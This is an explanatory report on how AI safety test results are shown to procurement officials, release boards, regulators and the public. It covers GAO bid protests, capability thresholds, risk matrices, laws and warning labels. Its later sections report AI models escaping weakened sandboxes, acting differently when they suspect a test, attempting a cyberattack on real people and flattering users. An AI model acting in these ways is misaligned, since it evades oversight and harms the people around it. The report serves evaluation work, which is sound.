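The cities bought AI through the same procedures they used for pencils and school buses. Purchases below a certain price were exempt from the usual checks, so employees could acquire cheap or free AI tools without review. That exemption makes some sense for pencils, because a small purchase can do little damage. But an employee could paste confidential case notes into a free chatbot, and the city might never ask how well the chatbot protects privacy.

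Some cities had begun to add questions about AI to their purchasing process, but employees still struggled to get information from vendors and to ask more of them. The sample leaned towards large cities, and small cities with fewer specialists may find this harder. The two interview studies share three authors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate teams would be.

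Federal requirements have also changed. During the interviews, the Biden administration issued a memo with governance requirements for federal agencies' use of AI. Johnson and colleagues note that the Trump administration has since revoked it. A city that copied its requirements from the memo would now have to justify them on its own.

### Adjectives and colours in federal purchasing

US federal agencies often compare bids using grades much like AILuminate's. Evaluators list a bid's strengths and weaknesses on factors such as technical approach and past performance. They then rate each factor, for example as outstanding, good, acceptable, marginal or unacceptable. Some agencies also give each rating a colour, such as blue for outstanding. A senior official reads the evaluation and chooses the winner. In a "best-value tradeoff", this official decides whether a better bid is worth a higher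 price.

A losing bidder can protest to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which checks whether the agency's decision was reasonable and followed its stated criteria. In *Enviremedial Services, Inc* (2025), GAO describes scores, colours and adjectives as "merely guides to intelligent decision-making" and expects officials to compare the bids themselves.

That case concerned maintenance at 18 Army Reserve sites in Georgia, North Carolina and South Carolina. The Army Corps of Engineers chose BryMak over Enviremedial on the basis of these ratings:

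| Factor | BryMak | Enviremedial |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the work | Good | Outstanding |
| Relevance of past work | Very relevant | Very relevant |
| Confidence based on past work | Substantial | Substantial |
| Price | $16,754,056 | $17,110,333 |

The official noted that both firms had the same rating for past performance, and judged that Enviremedial's better rating for understanding the work did not justify paying 2.1 percent more.

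But the two firms had received equal ratings despite having different records. The Corps had promised to give more consideration to firms with more experience with scattered sites and large areas. Evaluators had found all five of Enviremedial's past contracts very relevant, compared with three of BryMak's five. Four of Enviremedial's contracts were for the same Army Reserve division across a whole region, while BryMak had only one such contract. The official mentioned none of these differences in the final comparison.

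GAO upheld Enviremedial's protest in August 2025 because the official had not looked beyond the equal ratings. It also found mistakes in the evidence behind the ratings. For example, the Corps had credited BryMak with work on two contracts that its partner had carried out without it.

Even the price advantage depended on the order size chosen for the comparison. BryMak was 2.1 percent cheaper for the quantities that the Corps expected to order, but Enviremedial was 2.4 percent cheaper if the Corps ordered the maximum. An AI buyer could face the same problem when comparing models priced by use.

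AILuminate's grade of "Good" covers a wide range of violation rates, so an agency that bought the cheaper of two AI models because both were graded "Good" would repeat the Corps's mistake.

### What GAO leaves to the agency

The Corps compared the two firms again after the ruling. The ratings and prices in the table stayed the same, and BryMak won again, but the official explained the choice more fully. The official cited three "marginal" ratings on one of Enviremedial's past contracts, which indicated a serious problem that the firm had not yet shown how to correct. BryMak had no ratings that low. Enviremedial called the three ratings a "mere blip" in a record of 172 ratings, most of them exceptional.

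In *Enviremedial Services, Inc* (2026), GAO denied a second protest because the official had now weighed the two records and explained the choice. GAO doesn't require an agency to prefer the better average. By the same reasoning, a buyer could reject Model A for its 30 percent rate of safe responses on self-harm, despite its three scores of 90.

Sometimes an agency doesn't have to examine the findings behind the ratings. GAO's *Cydecor Inc* (2024) concerned a contract to support a military readiness reporting system. The agency had announced that the highest-rated bid with a reasonable price would win, so it did not need to weigh quality against price. The winner, SAIC, had three ratings of outstanding, while Cydecor had two ratings of outstanding and one of good.

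Cydecor argued that its outstanding ratings were a "bluer shade of blue" than SAIC's. It said all five of its past projects met all eleven experience criteria, while only two of SAIC's did. GAO agreed that the official had not examined the findings behind the ratings. The official had also used the wrong weights and recorded Cydecor's "good" as "acceptable". GAO still denied the protest because SAIC would have remained ahead with every error corrected. It added that if the ratings had tied, a detailed comparison might have been the only way to pick a winner.

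A city that promised to buy the highest-graded AI model at a reasonable price could end up choosing a model that barely earned the higher grade over one that barely missed it. The city would have no reason to ask whether the second model was much better on the hazard that mattered most to it.

Bidders also have little chance of winning a dispute about the line between two ratings. In GAO's *Science Applications International Corporation* (2026), SAIC had lost its bid for a computing contract with the Army Corps of Engineers. Its technical approach had three strengths and no weaknesses, but evaluators rated it good. SAIC argued that the approach met the agency's written definition of excellent, which required "numerous strengths" and a very low risk of failure. GAO replied that the definitions were internal instructions and gave bidders no rights. MLCommons, by contrast, publishes the cutoffs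 for each AILuminate grade, so a vendor can check its own grade.

Accenture won that contract with a rating of excellent and a bid of $1.43 billion, about 2.2 percent more than SAIC's. In the maintenance case, the Corps had refused to pay 2.1 percent more for a similar advantage in ratings. The request for bids on the maintenance contract gave price about as much weight as the other factors combined, while the one for the computing contract gave the technical factors significantly more weight than price. GAO accepted both choices. An AI buyer therefore needs to decide how much safety is worth before the bids arrive, because the ratings don't show how much extra to pay for it.

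Agencies still have to compare bids when they replace the adjectives with numbers. PubKGroup's *How Did the Agency Flub this Best-Value Tradeoff?* reports that GAO upheld a protest against an Air Force purchase that rested on little more than a mechanical comparison of numerical scores. PubKGroup also reports a nuclear cleanup case in which the Department of Energy gave two bidders identical adjectives, then found differences between them on two factors and chose the slightly more expensive bid. GAO considered those differences reasonable.

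### How price affects judgments of quality

Dekel and Schurr (2014), in *Cognitive Biases in Government Procurement*, found that evaluators who know the prices judge the quality of the cheaper bid too favourably, so price can count twice in a tradeoff where it should count once. They call this the lower-bid bias. Their evidence comes from a survey and three controlled experiments, which were the first on this question with procurement officials. The bias disappeared when evaluators finished judging quality before they learned the prices.

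Even a small bias can decide a close contest. Imagine that quality counts for 70 percent of the total score and price for 30 percent:

| | Quality score | Price score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dearer bid | 75 | 90 | 79.5 |
| Cheaper bid, judged without its price | 70 | 100 | 79.0 |
| Cheaper bid, judged with its price | 72 | 100 | 80.4 |

The two extra points for quality are invented, but they are enough to reverse the result.

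Price could change how an evaluator judges a model's unsafe test responses, for instance whether a 3 percent violation rate is acceptable or a vendor's explanation is convincing, but it can't change how many there were. Officials may also have their own reasons to favour a low price. In EconPol's *Procurement Officials Aim to Avoid Bidders with Bad Reputation*, a researcher who studied German and Finnish officials says they consider going over budget much worse than coming in under it, perhaps because overruns attract public criticism. But the same study found that their main priority was to avoid firms with a bad reputation, so low prices don't always win.

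### A format for buyers

The following format is filled in for a city that wants an AI assistant to answer residents' questions about housing support. Residents will enter personal details and some will be in crisis, so the city sets minimum requirements for privacy and self-harm. It requires at least 50 percent safe responses, which fits Models A and B but would be far too low for a real service.

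**Part 1: minimum requirements**

| Requirement | Model A | Model B | Tester and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm: at least 50% safe | **Fail**: 150 of 500, 30% (26.1 to 34.2) | **Pass**: 300 of 500, 60% (55.6 to 64.2) | Independent laboratory, October 2026 |
| Privacy: at least 50% safe | **Pass**: 450 of 500, 90% (87.1 to 92.3) | **Pass**: 300 of 500, 60% (55.6 to 64.2) | Independent laboratory, October 2026 |

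**Part 2: safe responses in the intended use**

| Type of question | Model A | Model B | Tester and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Includes another person's details | 180 of 200, 90% (85.1 to 93.4) | 120 of 200, 60% (53.1 to 66.5) | City staff, November 2026 |
| Comes from a resident in crisis | 60 of 200, 30% (24.1 to 36.7) | 120 of 200, 60% (53.1 to 66.5) | City staff, November 2026 |
| Is in Spanish | Not tested | Not tested | None |

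The minimum requirements come first so that Model A's good results on privacy can't offset its failure on self-harm. Federal purchasing has a precedent for this. In a recent decision, GAO describes a request for bids in which only bidders rated acceptable or higher on certain factors could win. The city decides which hazards get a minimum and at what level. It might add one for cyberattacks, since anyone can use a public assistant, and Model A would fail that requirement too.

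A model passes here only if its whole confidence interval is above the required level, and fails only if the whole interval is below it. Any other result counts as insufficient evidence. If Model B had given 12 safe responses in 20 tests, its rate would still be 60 percent, but the interval would run from 38.7 to 78.1 percent and the city would have to ask for more tests. The intervals come from standard statistics, but the strictness of the rule is a judgment, and a city could reasonably be less strict about a minor hazard.

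Part 2 still shows Model A, which failed, so that the official can see what the city gives up by excluding it. Experiments, including some with policymakers, support side-by-side comparison. The case for testing with the city's own kinds of questions rests more on judgment, though the scaffold tests give it some support. City staff should test the vendor's finished product and record its version, because a later update could change the results.

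The format includes the tester, date and counts because vendors left such details out of the FactSheets. An official who sees only "internal testing" can't tell who ran the test or how large it was. The row for Spanish shows a gap that a vendor could otherwise leave out. Nobody appears to have tested whether these details, or the format as a whole, help officials choose better.

Both tables leave out price because the city would open the prices only after officials had completed both parts and written down how the models differ. This order follows Dekel and Schurr, whose experiments support it for bids in general but did not involve AI safety results.

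Another department could make the opposite choice with the same format. The city's lawyers, whose needs resemble those of the law firm described earlier, might set minimum requirements only for privacy and defamation. Both models would meet them, and Model A would lead by 30 points on each.

The format would not help with tools that employees can get without a review. A city could require it for any AI system that handles personal data or talks to residents, even a free one.

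## How regulators and release boards read thresholds and summaries

A regulator or release board often has to judge how much a difference matters, such as whether a model with ten times as many violations deserves ten times as much concern. Toma and Bell (2022), in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact*, tested how well 191 officials from 22 US federal agencies, most of them in senior posts, make such judgments about government programmes. Each official read about imaginary programmes and chose the highest cost at which they would support funding each one, from under $1,000 to $1 billion. The researchers randomly varied how many people a programme reached, how long its effects lasted, and whether the reported outcome was the final goal (such as joining a health group) or only a step towards it (such as clicking on an advertisement).

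For each 1 percent increase in a programme's impact, the amount the officials would pay rose by about 0.33 percent (an elasticity of 0.33). At that rate, they would pay only about twice as much for a programme with ten times the impact. Two decision aids made the officials more responsive to impact, adding 0.20 to the elasticity in the pooled estimate. One aid showed two versions of a programme side by side, and the other converted each possible price into an annual cost per person helped. The last column of this table is calculated from the elasticities.

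| Display | Elasticity | Value placed on ten times the impact |
|---|---|---|
| One programme at a time | 0.33 | 2.1 times as much |
| Cost per person per year added | 0.53 | 3.4 times as much |
| Two versions side by side | 0.59 | 3.9 times as much |

Preferences alone can't explain the weak response to impact, because the aids added no new facts about a programme's impact. An official may still have good reasons, such as political appeal, to value a small programme almost as much as a large one. In a parallel experiment with the public, described in the World Bank's *How sensitive are policymakers to impact?*, the typical participant expected people to value a programme ten times as highly if its impact rose tenfold, but participants' own valuations rose far less.

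The benefit of the aids disappeared as soon as the researchers removed them, so a board would need them at every decision. The side-by-side test was easier than most comparisons of AI models, because one version of the programme was at least as good as the other on every feature. According to the Office of Evaluation Sciences' *Understanding and Improving How Policymakers Respond to Program Impact*, only 13 percent of the invited officials took part, and half of the participants finished within 23 minutes. A release board would usually take longer and could ask questions.

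### When a single number helps

The cost calculator multiplied a programme's features together. Suppose a programme reaches 1 million people and gets 10 percent of them to click on an advertisement, 1 in 100 of those who click joins a health group, and the effect lasts one year. The benefit is 1,000 person-years, so at a price of $3 million the programme costs $3,000 per person per year. The officials could have calculated this themselves, but they responded more to impact when the calculator did it for them.

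It makes sense to give a board a single number when the parts combine into a meaningful unit, such as violations per day. If a service receives 20,000 requests a day about self-harm, a violation rate of 2 percent on those requests means 400 violations a day, and a rate of 1 percent means 200. The board can compare those numbers without deciding how to weight the parts.

An average of results on privacy and weapons has no such unit, because it depends on weights that someone has to choose. Toma and Bell's experiment therefore doesn't support averaging unlike hazards. Their calculator also involves a value judgment, since it counts ten years of benefit for one person the same as one year for ten people, but an official can easily see and question that choice.

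### From a test to "reached" or "not reached"

Many release decisions depend on capability thresholds instead of rates. Google DeepMind defines its critical capability levels as those at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm "absent mitigation measures". Evaluators test for the capability, and someone at the company judges whether the model has reached the level. If it has, the company must decide whether its safeguards are strong enough. A table of verdicts condenses these tests and judgments into one row per threshold, with one or two words in each cell.

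Anthropic's November 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 shows how much can lie behind such a verdict. In one test, teams used the model for up to 16 hours on a research task about bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Graders then scored their reports. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the main results:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Highest feasibility score so far | 3 out of 10 |
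| Estimated time to reproduce the work without the model | 15 working days (8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5) |
| Participants who said the task would have been impossible in 16 hours without the model | 13 of 16 |

Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached CB-2, the second of its biology thresholds. Mowshowitz agreed, but asked what higher number would have changed the verdict. Without that number, a board can't tell whether 3 out of 10 is close to the threshold or far below it.

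The verdict also leaves out how precise the results are. Thirteen of 16 is 81 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 57 to 93 percent, and this figure measures participants' opinions about what they could have done alone. "Not reached" also does not show how hard the testers tried to bring out the model's abilities. The teams reported significant problems with the product and its tools, so they might have scored higher with better software.

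A board also needs to know whether the safeguards were on during an evaluation. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products that share the same underlying model, but Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards. A finding about the model's capability applies to both products, but the risk of releasing them differs. Samadi's *Reading Tables in AI Safety Reports* (2026) lists seven questions to ask about any safety table, including questions about the state of the safeguards, the threshold, the uncertainty and the public claim that the table supports.

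Even a precise result may measure something other than the capability the threshold describes. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, gives the example of a model that can spot errors planted in published laboratory protocols. That ability is not direct evidence that the model could help someone fix a failed experiment.

A verdict sometimes depends largely on comparison with another model. In its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic argued that the model showed no new concerning properties and was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already rated as posing very low alignment risk. Comparisons like this save work, but any mistake in assessing the first model may carry over to the second.

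### Near misses and disputed verdicts

A model just below a threshold gets the same "not reached" result as a much weaker one. Google DeepMind partly solves this by setting an early-warning line below some thresholds. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' policy documents, records that Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyber capabilities but not the critical level. The Future of Life Institute (2025) reported a similar case, in which a model crossed an early-warning line for cyber assistance although both levels tested were "unreached". A board that saw only the final verdicts would miss both warnings.

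A summary rating can also overstate a risk. According to Samadi, OpenAI classed GPT-4o as medium risk overall in 2024 because its persuasion score had marginally crossed the line from low. The model's text was no more persuasive in aggregate than text by professionals, though it did better in three of twelve cases. Someone who saw only the "medium" rating would probably have expected a more persuasive model.

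People can also disagree while using the same words. Mowshowitz accepted the biology verdict on Mythos 5.2 but rejected Anthropic's decision that the model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. He cited an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that AI was already making research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast.

METR (2026) wrote in the system card that it was uncertain but thought the model unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development. Its observations dated from September 23, almost seven weeks before the release, and relied on API access and some information from Anthropic. METR refers readers to a later report for which it had much more internal information. A board should see the date and terms of access beside any outside opinion.

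### Thresholds without numbers

Developers seldom say in advance which result would count as reaching a threshold. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the safety policies of twelve companies on 65 criteria. Eight of the twelve scored 10 percent or less on whether their policies set numerical thresholds for risk. Most used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without saying how much help to an attacker would be meaningful.

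No company scored above 10 percent on numerical targets for the safeguards that protect a released model. Such a target might be that fewer than 1 percent of attempts to get past the safeguards succeed. Without a target, a board can learn that a model has reached a dangerous level and has safeguards in place, but it has no agreed way to decide whether those safeguards are good enough.

OpenAI's policy came closer than most to setting a threshold that a board could check against records. One of its thresholds for AI that improves itself requires a generation's worth of model progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. The board would still have to decide what counts as a generation.

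Stelling and colleagues judged the companies' written policies rather than their practices, and several companies have since revised those policies. Google DeepMind (2025) added "tracked capability levels" to its framework in an April 2026 update. An outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the change but found that the framework still relied on internal judgment. Thresholds can also change between reports. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists new versions of the company's thresholds for automating AI research and for developing novel biological and chemical weapons, so a board comparing verdicts from before and after the change needs the wording of both versions.

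A good argument against precise thresholds is that nobody knows exactly which test score corresponds to a real danger, and a developer could train a model to stay just below a published number. But a developer who sets no number before testing can more easily decide afterwards that the result was acceptable. Using a number to trigger a closer review, rather than to decide the verdict automatically, would reduce both problems.

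### When a model suspects a test

A low rate of bad behaviour is less reassuring if the model suspected it was being tested. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports results from tests with a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to keep a model away from other systems. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 39 percent for the earlier Mythos 5. Kovacs (2026) reported the improvement in a trade press headline, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*.

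The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a version of the model before its release. In 96 percent of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

No one can simply correct the 3.1 percent for this. Suppose that the 96 percent also applied to the sandbox tests and that there were 1,000 scenarios. The model would have escaped in 31 of them and suspected nothing in 40. Anywhere from none to all of the 31 escapes could be among those 40, so the escape rate when the model suspected nothing could be anywhere from 0 to 78 percent. This range is only an illustration, because the two figures come from different tests.

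A model that suspects it is being tested may not act on that suspicion. Using tools that read a model's internal states, Anthropic found that awareness of a test shaped one of the model's choices in 43 percent of transcripts from an automated audit of Mythos 5.2, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the system card gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness improved or worsened the model's behavior. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI had already disagreed, over earlier results, about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they noticed the tests.

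The caveat matters less for bad results. During an AISI evaluation in July 2026, Mythos 5 attempted a cyberattack on real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model believes it is in a simulation. By that reasoning, the 39 percent for Mythos 5 is still a serious warning, while the 3.1 percent for Mythos 5.2 may be too low.

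The caveat should therefore appear in the same cell as the number and in the same size type, as in "3.1% of scenarios; model may have suspected a test, effect unknown", because a footnote would be easier to miss. Reporting separate rates for scenarios with and without signs of suspicion would be better still, since a board could then see whether they differ. These recommendations are judgments, as no experiment appears to have tested where such a caveat works best.

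### Grids of likelihood and severity

Some boards see risks on a risk matrix, a grid of likelihood against severity with cells usually coloured from green for low risk to red for high risk. According to Stelling and colleagues, the AI company Cohere rates both the likelihood and severity of harms from "Low" to "Very High", which are the two ratings a risk matrix needs.

In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox argued that risk matrices can mislead even when filled in correctly. A typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction, perhaps less than 10 percent, of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. Very different risks often share a cell, and a smaller risk can get a worse colour than a larger one.

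A simple grid might divide likelihood at 50 percent and severity at 50 points out of 100. A risk that is low on both is green, and a risk that is high on one is amber.

| Risk | Likelihood | Severity | Expected harm | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent privacy leaks | 45% | 45 | 20.3 | Green |
| Serious cyberattack | 15% | 60 | 9.0 | Amber |

The expected harm (likelihood multiplied by severity) is more than twice as large for the privacy leaks, yet a board that followed the colours would deal with the cyberattack first. Cox showed that if more severe risks are generally less likely, a matrix can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. AI hazards may well follow this pattern, with frequent minor violations and rare catastrophes.

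A board could reasonably rank the cyberattack first because it wants to give severe harms extra weight, but that weighting doesn't help it distinguish between risks that share a cell. If "very unlikely" means anything below 1 percent, a catastrophe with a 1 in 200 chance gets the same colour as one with a 1 in a million chance.

Randomised studies have found that the design of a risk matrix affects how people read it. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,699 people. A matrix was not always better than text. When each step on a scale stood for a much larger increase than the one before, people understood the matrix better if its labels showed this (for example, 1, 10, 100 instead of 1, 2, 3).

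*Do Colored Cells in Risk Matrices Affect Decision-Making and Risk Perception?* (Proto, Recchia and colleagues, 2023) reports preliminary evidence that people place extra value on reducing a risk when the reduction crosses a colour boundary. The effect was stronger, or appeared only, among people who were good with numbers, as many release board members probably are. A safeguard that moves a risk from amber to green could therefore win more support than one that achieves a larger reduction within amber. Listing each risk's estimated likelihood and severity as ranges avoids the colour boundaries but takes longer to read.

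### What the laws require

None of the main laws on advanced AI models appears to prescribe one format for results. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results. Developers may put the summaries in a system card, and the law doesn't require a particular table, scale or confidence interval.

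SB 53 may discourage precise thresholds. Stelling and colleagues note that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. It is easier to show that a developer broke a promise to act at a measured rate of 20 percent than a promise to act on "meaningful uplift".

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. It requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). These duties cover what developers must disclose and who checks it, but not how test results are displayed.

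The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes furthest. Developers who sign it agree to define measurable tiers of risk, allow a safety margin and explain to the EU's AI Office why they consider a model's risks acceptable. They also supply at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so officials can see some of the results behind a summary figure. But developers may present their risk estimates as a score, a matrix, a probability distribution or in another adequate format, so they can still comply using the kind of grid that Cox criticised.

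In a model framework that draws on the code and SB 53, METR describes comparing evaluation results with risk tiers and then checking the safeguards against the measured risk. These steps could be used with many kinds of table. In Britain, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute wants to help develop technical standards and is not seeking to mandate requirements. Regulators who want comparable reports could still propose a common format as part of such standards.

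### A format for regulators and boards

The format below uses an invented model, Model F, and its predecessor. A model meets the threshold if it completes an attack on a simulated company network without human help in at least 20 percent of attempts. The developer set this number before testing began.

**Part 1: verdict and results**

| | Predecessor | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| **Verdict** | **Not reached** | **Insufficient evidence** |
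| Successful attacks, safeguards off | 4 of 100, 4% (1.6 to 9.8) | 14 of 100, 14% (8.5 to 22.1) |
| Of these attempts: model suspected a test | 1 of 20, 5% (0.9 to 23.6) | 6 of 61, 9.8% (4.6 to 19.8) |
| Of these attempts: no sign of suspicion | 3 of 80, 3.8% (1.3 to 10.5) | 8 of 39, 20.5% (10.8 to 35.5) |
| Successful attacks, safeguards on | 0 of 100, 0% (0 to 3.7) | 2 of 100, 2% (0.6 to 7.0) |

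**Part 2: evidence behind the verdict on Model F**

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Tester and access | Outside laboratory with full access; the developer could correct facts but not change conclusions |
| Effort | Four experts for three weeks, using standard attack tools |
| Version and date | Version of October 1, 2026; the developer has changed only the safeguards since |
| Disagreement | One of three reviewers would treat the threshold as reached |
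| Next step | 300 more attempts, or release with the safeguards required above the threshold |

An ordinary table of verdicts would probably list Model F as "not reached", because its 14 percent rate is below the 20 percent threshold. The format follows the same rule as the one for procurement officers and lists "insufficient evidence", because the confidence interval includes 20 percent. If the rate stayed at 14 percent over 400 attempts, the interval would run from 10.9 to 17.7 percent and the verdict would become "not reached".

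The predecessor's results are in the next column because officials in Toma and Bell's study responded more to differences they saw side by side. Here the comparison shows that the measured success rate has more than tripled, which a board would not learn from two separate reports that both gave the result as "not reached".

The result with safeguards on is the more relevant one for a public release. The result with safeguards off matters if someone might steal the model or remove its protections. In the two rows on suspicion, the 20.5 percent success rate for attempts that didn't make the model suspicious is a good reason to test further before deciding. It shouldn't be treated as a corrected overall rate, because the attempts that did make the model suspicious may also have been harder.

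Part 2 follows a practice some outside reviewers already use. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, begin by saying that they worked only from the company's internal report and that their review was relatively lightweight. They add that Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, and that it made no redactions. These facts make it much easier for a board to decide how much weight to give their opinion.

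A release board can use the format as it stands, with one copy for each threshold. A regulator would have difficulty using it to compare developers, because each company writes its own thresholds. "Not reached" at one company could describe a more capable model than "reached" at another. The regulator could ask every developer to run the same test under the same conditions and put the results in the first row below the verdict.

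## What the public learns from grades, labels and headlines

Few people will ever open a system card. They are more likely to see a banner in a chat window, a badge on a product, a letter grade in a news story or a chart on social media.

### Warning labels on a chatbot

Some legislators want chatbots to carry warnings about sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them even when they are wrong. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues tested whether such warnings protect people in a preregistered study, *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (June 2026). The 2,610 participants each discussed a real conflict in their lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable. One group saw no label. A second saw a banner saying that the chatbot was AI, not human. A third read that it might agree with them even when they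 were wrong, and a fourth also read that this harms people's relationships and well-being.

The banner that only identified the chatbot as AI had no detectable effect. The next table shows the effects of the two stronger warnings relative to no label, in standard deviations, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets.

| Outcome | Warning about agreement | Warning about agreement and its harms |
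|---|---|---|
| Moral trust in the chatbot | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Perceived objectivity | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief that one was in the right | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) |
| Intention to repair the conflict | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

Even the largest effect is small. If we picked one person at random from the group with that warning and one from the group without a label, the person from the warning group would trust the chatbot less than the other about 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the warning had no effect.

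The warnings had statistically significant effects on trust, perceived objectivity and likelihood of return, but not on people's belief that they were in the right or their intention to repair the conflict. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change how people see the chatbot but do not reliably reduce its influence. The contrast is less sharp than that, because the strongest warning reduced perceived objectivity by 0.11 and belief in being right by 0.09. The researchers had decided in advance that an effect of 0.15 would be large enough to matter, and the intervals for this belief extend past 0.15, so a modest benefit is still possible. For intention to repair the conflict, the strongest warning's interval excludes an improvement of 0.15, so the evidence against a meaningful benefit is firmer.

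The warnings did not make people feel less understood or cared for by the chatbot. If flattery works through those feelings, a user could know that the chatbot flatters everyone and still end the conversation convinced they are right.

Disclosure may help people decide whether to use a chatbot, but it seems to do little to protect them once the conversation has started. A developer who adds a banner without changing the model's behaviour has probably not removed much of the harm. The study measured people's intentions after one conversation, so it can't show whether they later apologised or went back to the chatbot.

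### Labels meant to raise trust

Other labels are meant to reassure people, but experiments on whether they do have had mixed results. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues, 2025) cites one study in which trust labels for AI increased users' trust and another, by Wischnewski and colleagues, that found no evidence of an increase. Wischnewski's team suggested that labels work best for moderately trustworthy systems and have less effect for very trustworthy or very untrustworthy ones. This could explain the difference, but it is the team's interpretation of its results and still needs a direct test.

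The wording of a label may matter less than the debate over it suggests. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"* (Dorsch and Deroy, 2024), 478 people read guidelines for either "trustworthy AI" or "reliable AI", then considered three scenarios in which AI helped a driver with planning, parking or steering. The word "trustworthy" did not significantly change how much people blamed the AI, how confident they would feel driving with it or how much they trusted it in general. It did lead them to rate the AI as easier to use and more benevolent.

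Those were two significant results out of 13 comparisons. If the word had no effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of getting two or more would be about 14 percent. Every participant saw one of the two words, so the study can't show whether either label raises trust compared with no label. If the benevolence result is real, it is a reason to avoid the word, because a parking assistant has no goodwill towards its driver.

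Fischer and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners about a label modelled on the EU's energy labels, which rated AI models on properties such as accuracy and energy use. Most liked its simplicity. One compared it to shopping for a washing machine and called it very consumer-friendly, "if what it says is true". Their trust depended heavily on who issued the label, though they disagreed about whether developers should certify their own models. The interviewees had volunteered for a study about AI labels, so they were probably more interested in such labels than most people are.

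A label can raise trust without helping people tell safe systems from unsafe ones. Suppose people rate their trust in a safe chatbot and an unsafe one at 60 out of 100 each. A badge that raises both ratings to 70 doesn't help anyone choose between them. A label that moves the safe chatbot to 70 and the unsafe one to 45 lowers average trust, but people's trust then better matches how safe each chatbot is. An experiment can only detect this improvement if it includes systems that differ in safety, as Kaufman and colleagues' study of loan models did. Ibrahim and colleagues tested a warning only on a sycophantic chatbot, for which lower trust was appropriate. The same warning might have lowered trust in an honest chatbot just as much.

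### Who grades whom in the AI Safety Index

The best-known public grades are for companies, not models. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stronger action on the risks of advanced AI, published its *AI Safety Index* (2026) in July. Seven outside experts graded nine AI companies. The institute's staff collected evidence up to June 3 on 37 indicators in six domains, using public sources and a survey of the companies. Each expert graded the domains they knew about and decided how to weight the indicators. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain grades to get each company's overall grade.

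This table shows six of the companies and four of the domains. Existential Safety covers plans and research for keeping more capable future AI under control.

| Company | Overall | Current Harms | Governance | Existential Safety | Information Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | B | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C | C | D+ | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D- | D+ | F | D+ |
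| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | C- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | C- | D- | F | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | F | F | F | D |

Only the Current Harms domain uses models' scores on safety benchmarks, which make up four of its nine indicators. The other five include watermarking, privacy, military work and the company's response to serious incidents. If the experts had weighted all nine equally, benchmark scores would have determined about 7 percent of a company's overall grade. Most of the rest depends on matters such as whistleblowing policies, published safety plans and positions on legislation.

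Someone choosing between a Meta model and an Alibaba model by overall grade would pick Meta's, but Alibaba is ahead in the one domain that includes model test results. Even that lead is weak evidence about the models, because the experts also considered Meta's record on child safety. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* warns that the scores do not certify how safely individual models perform.

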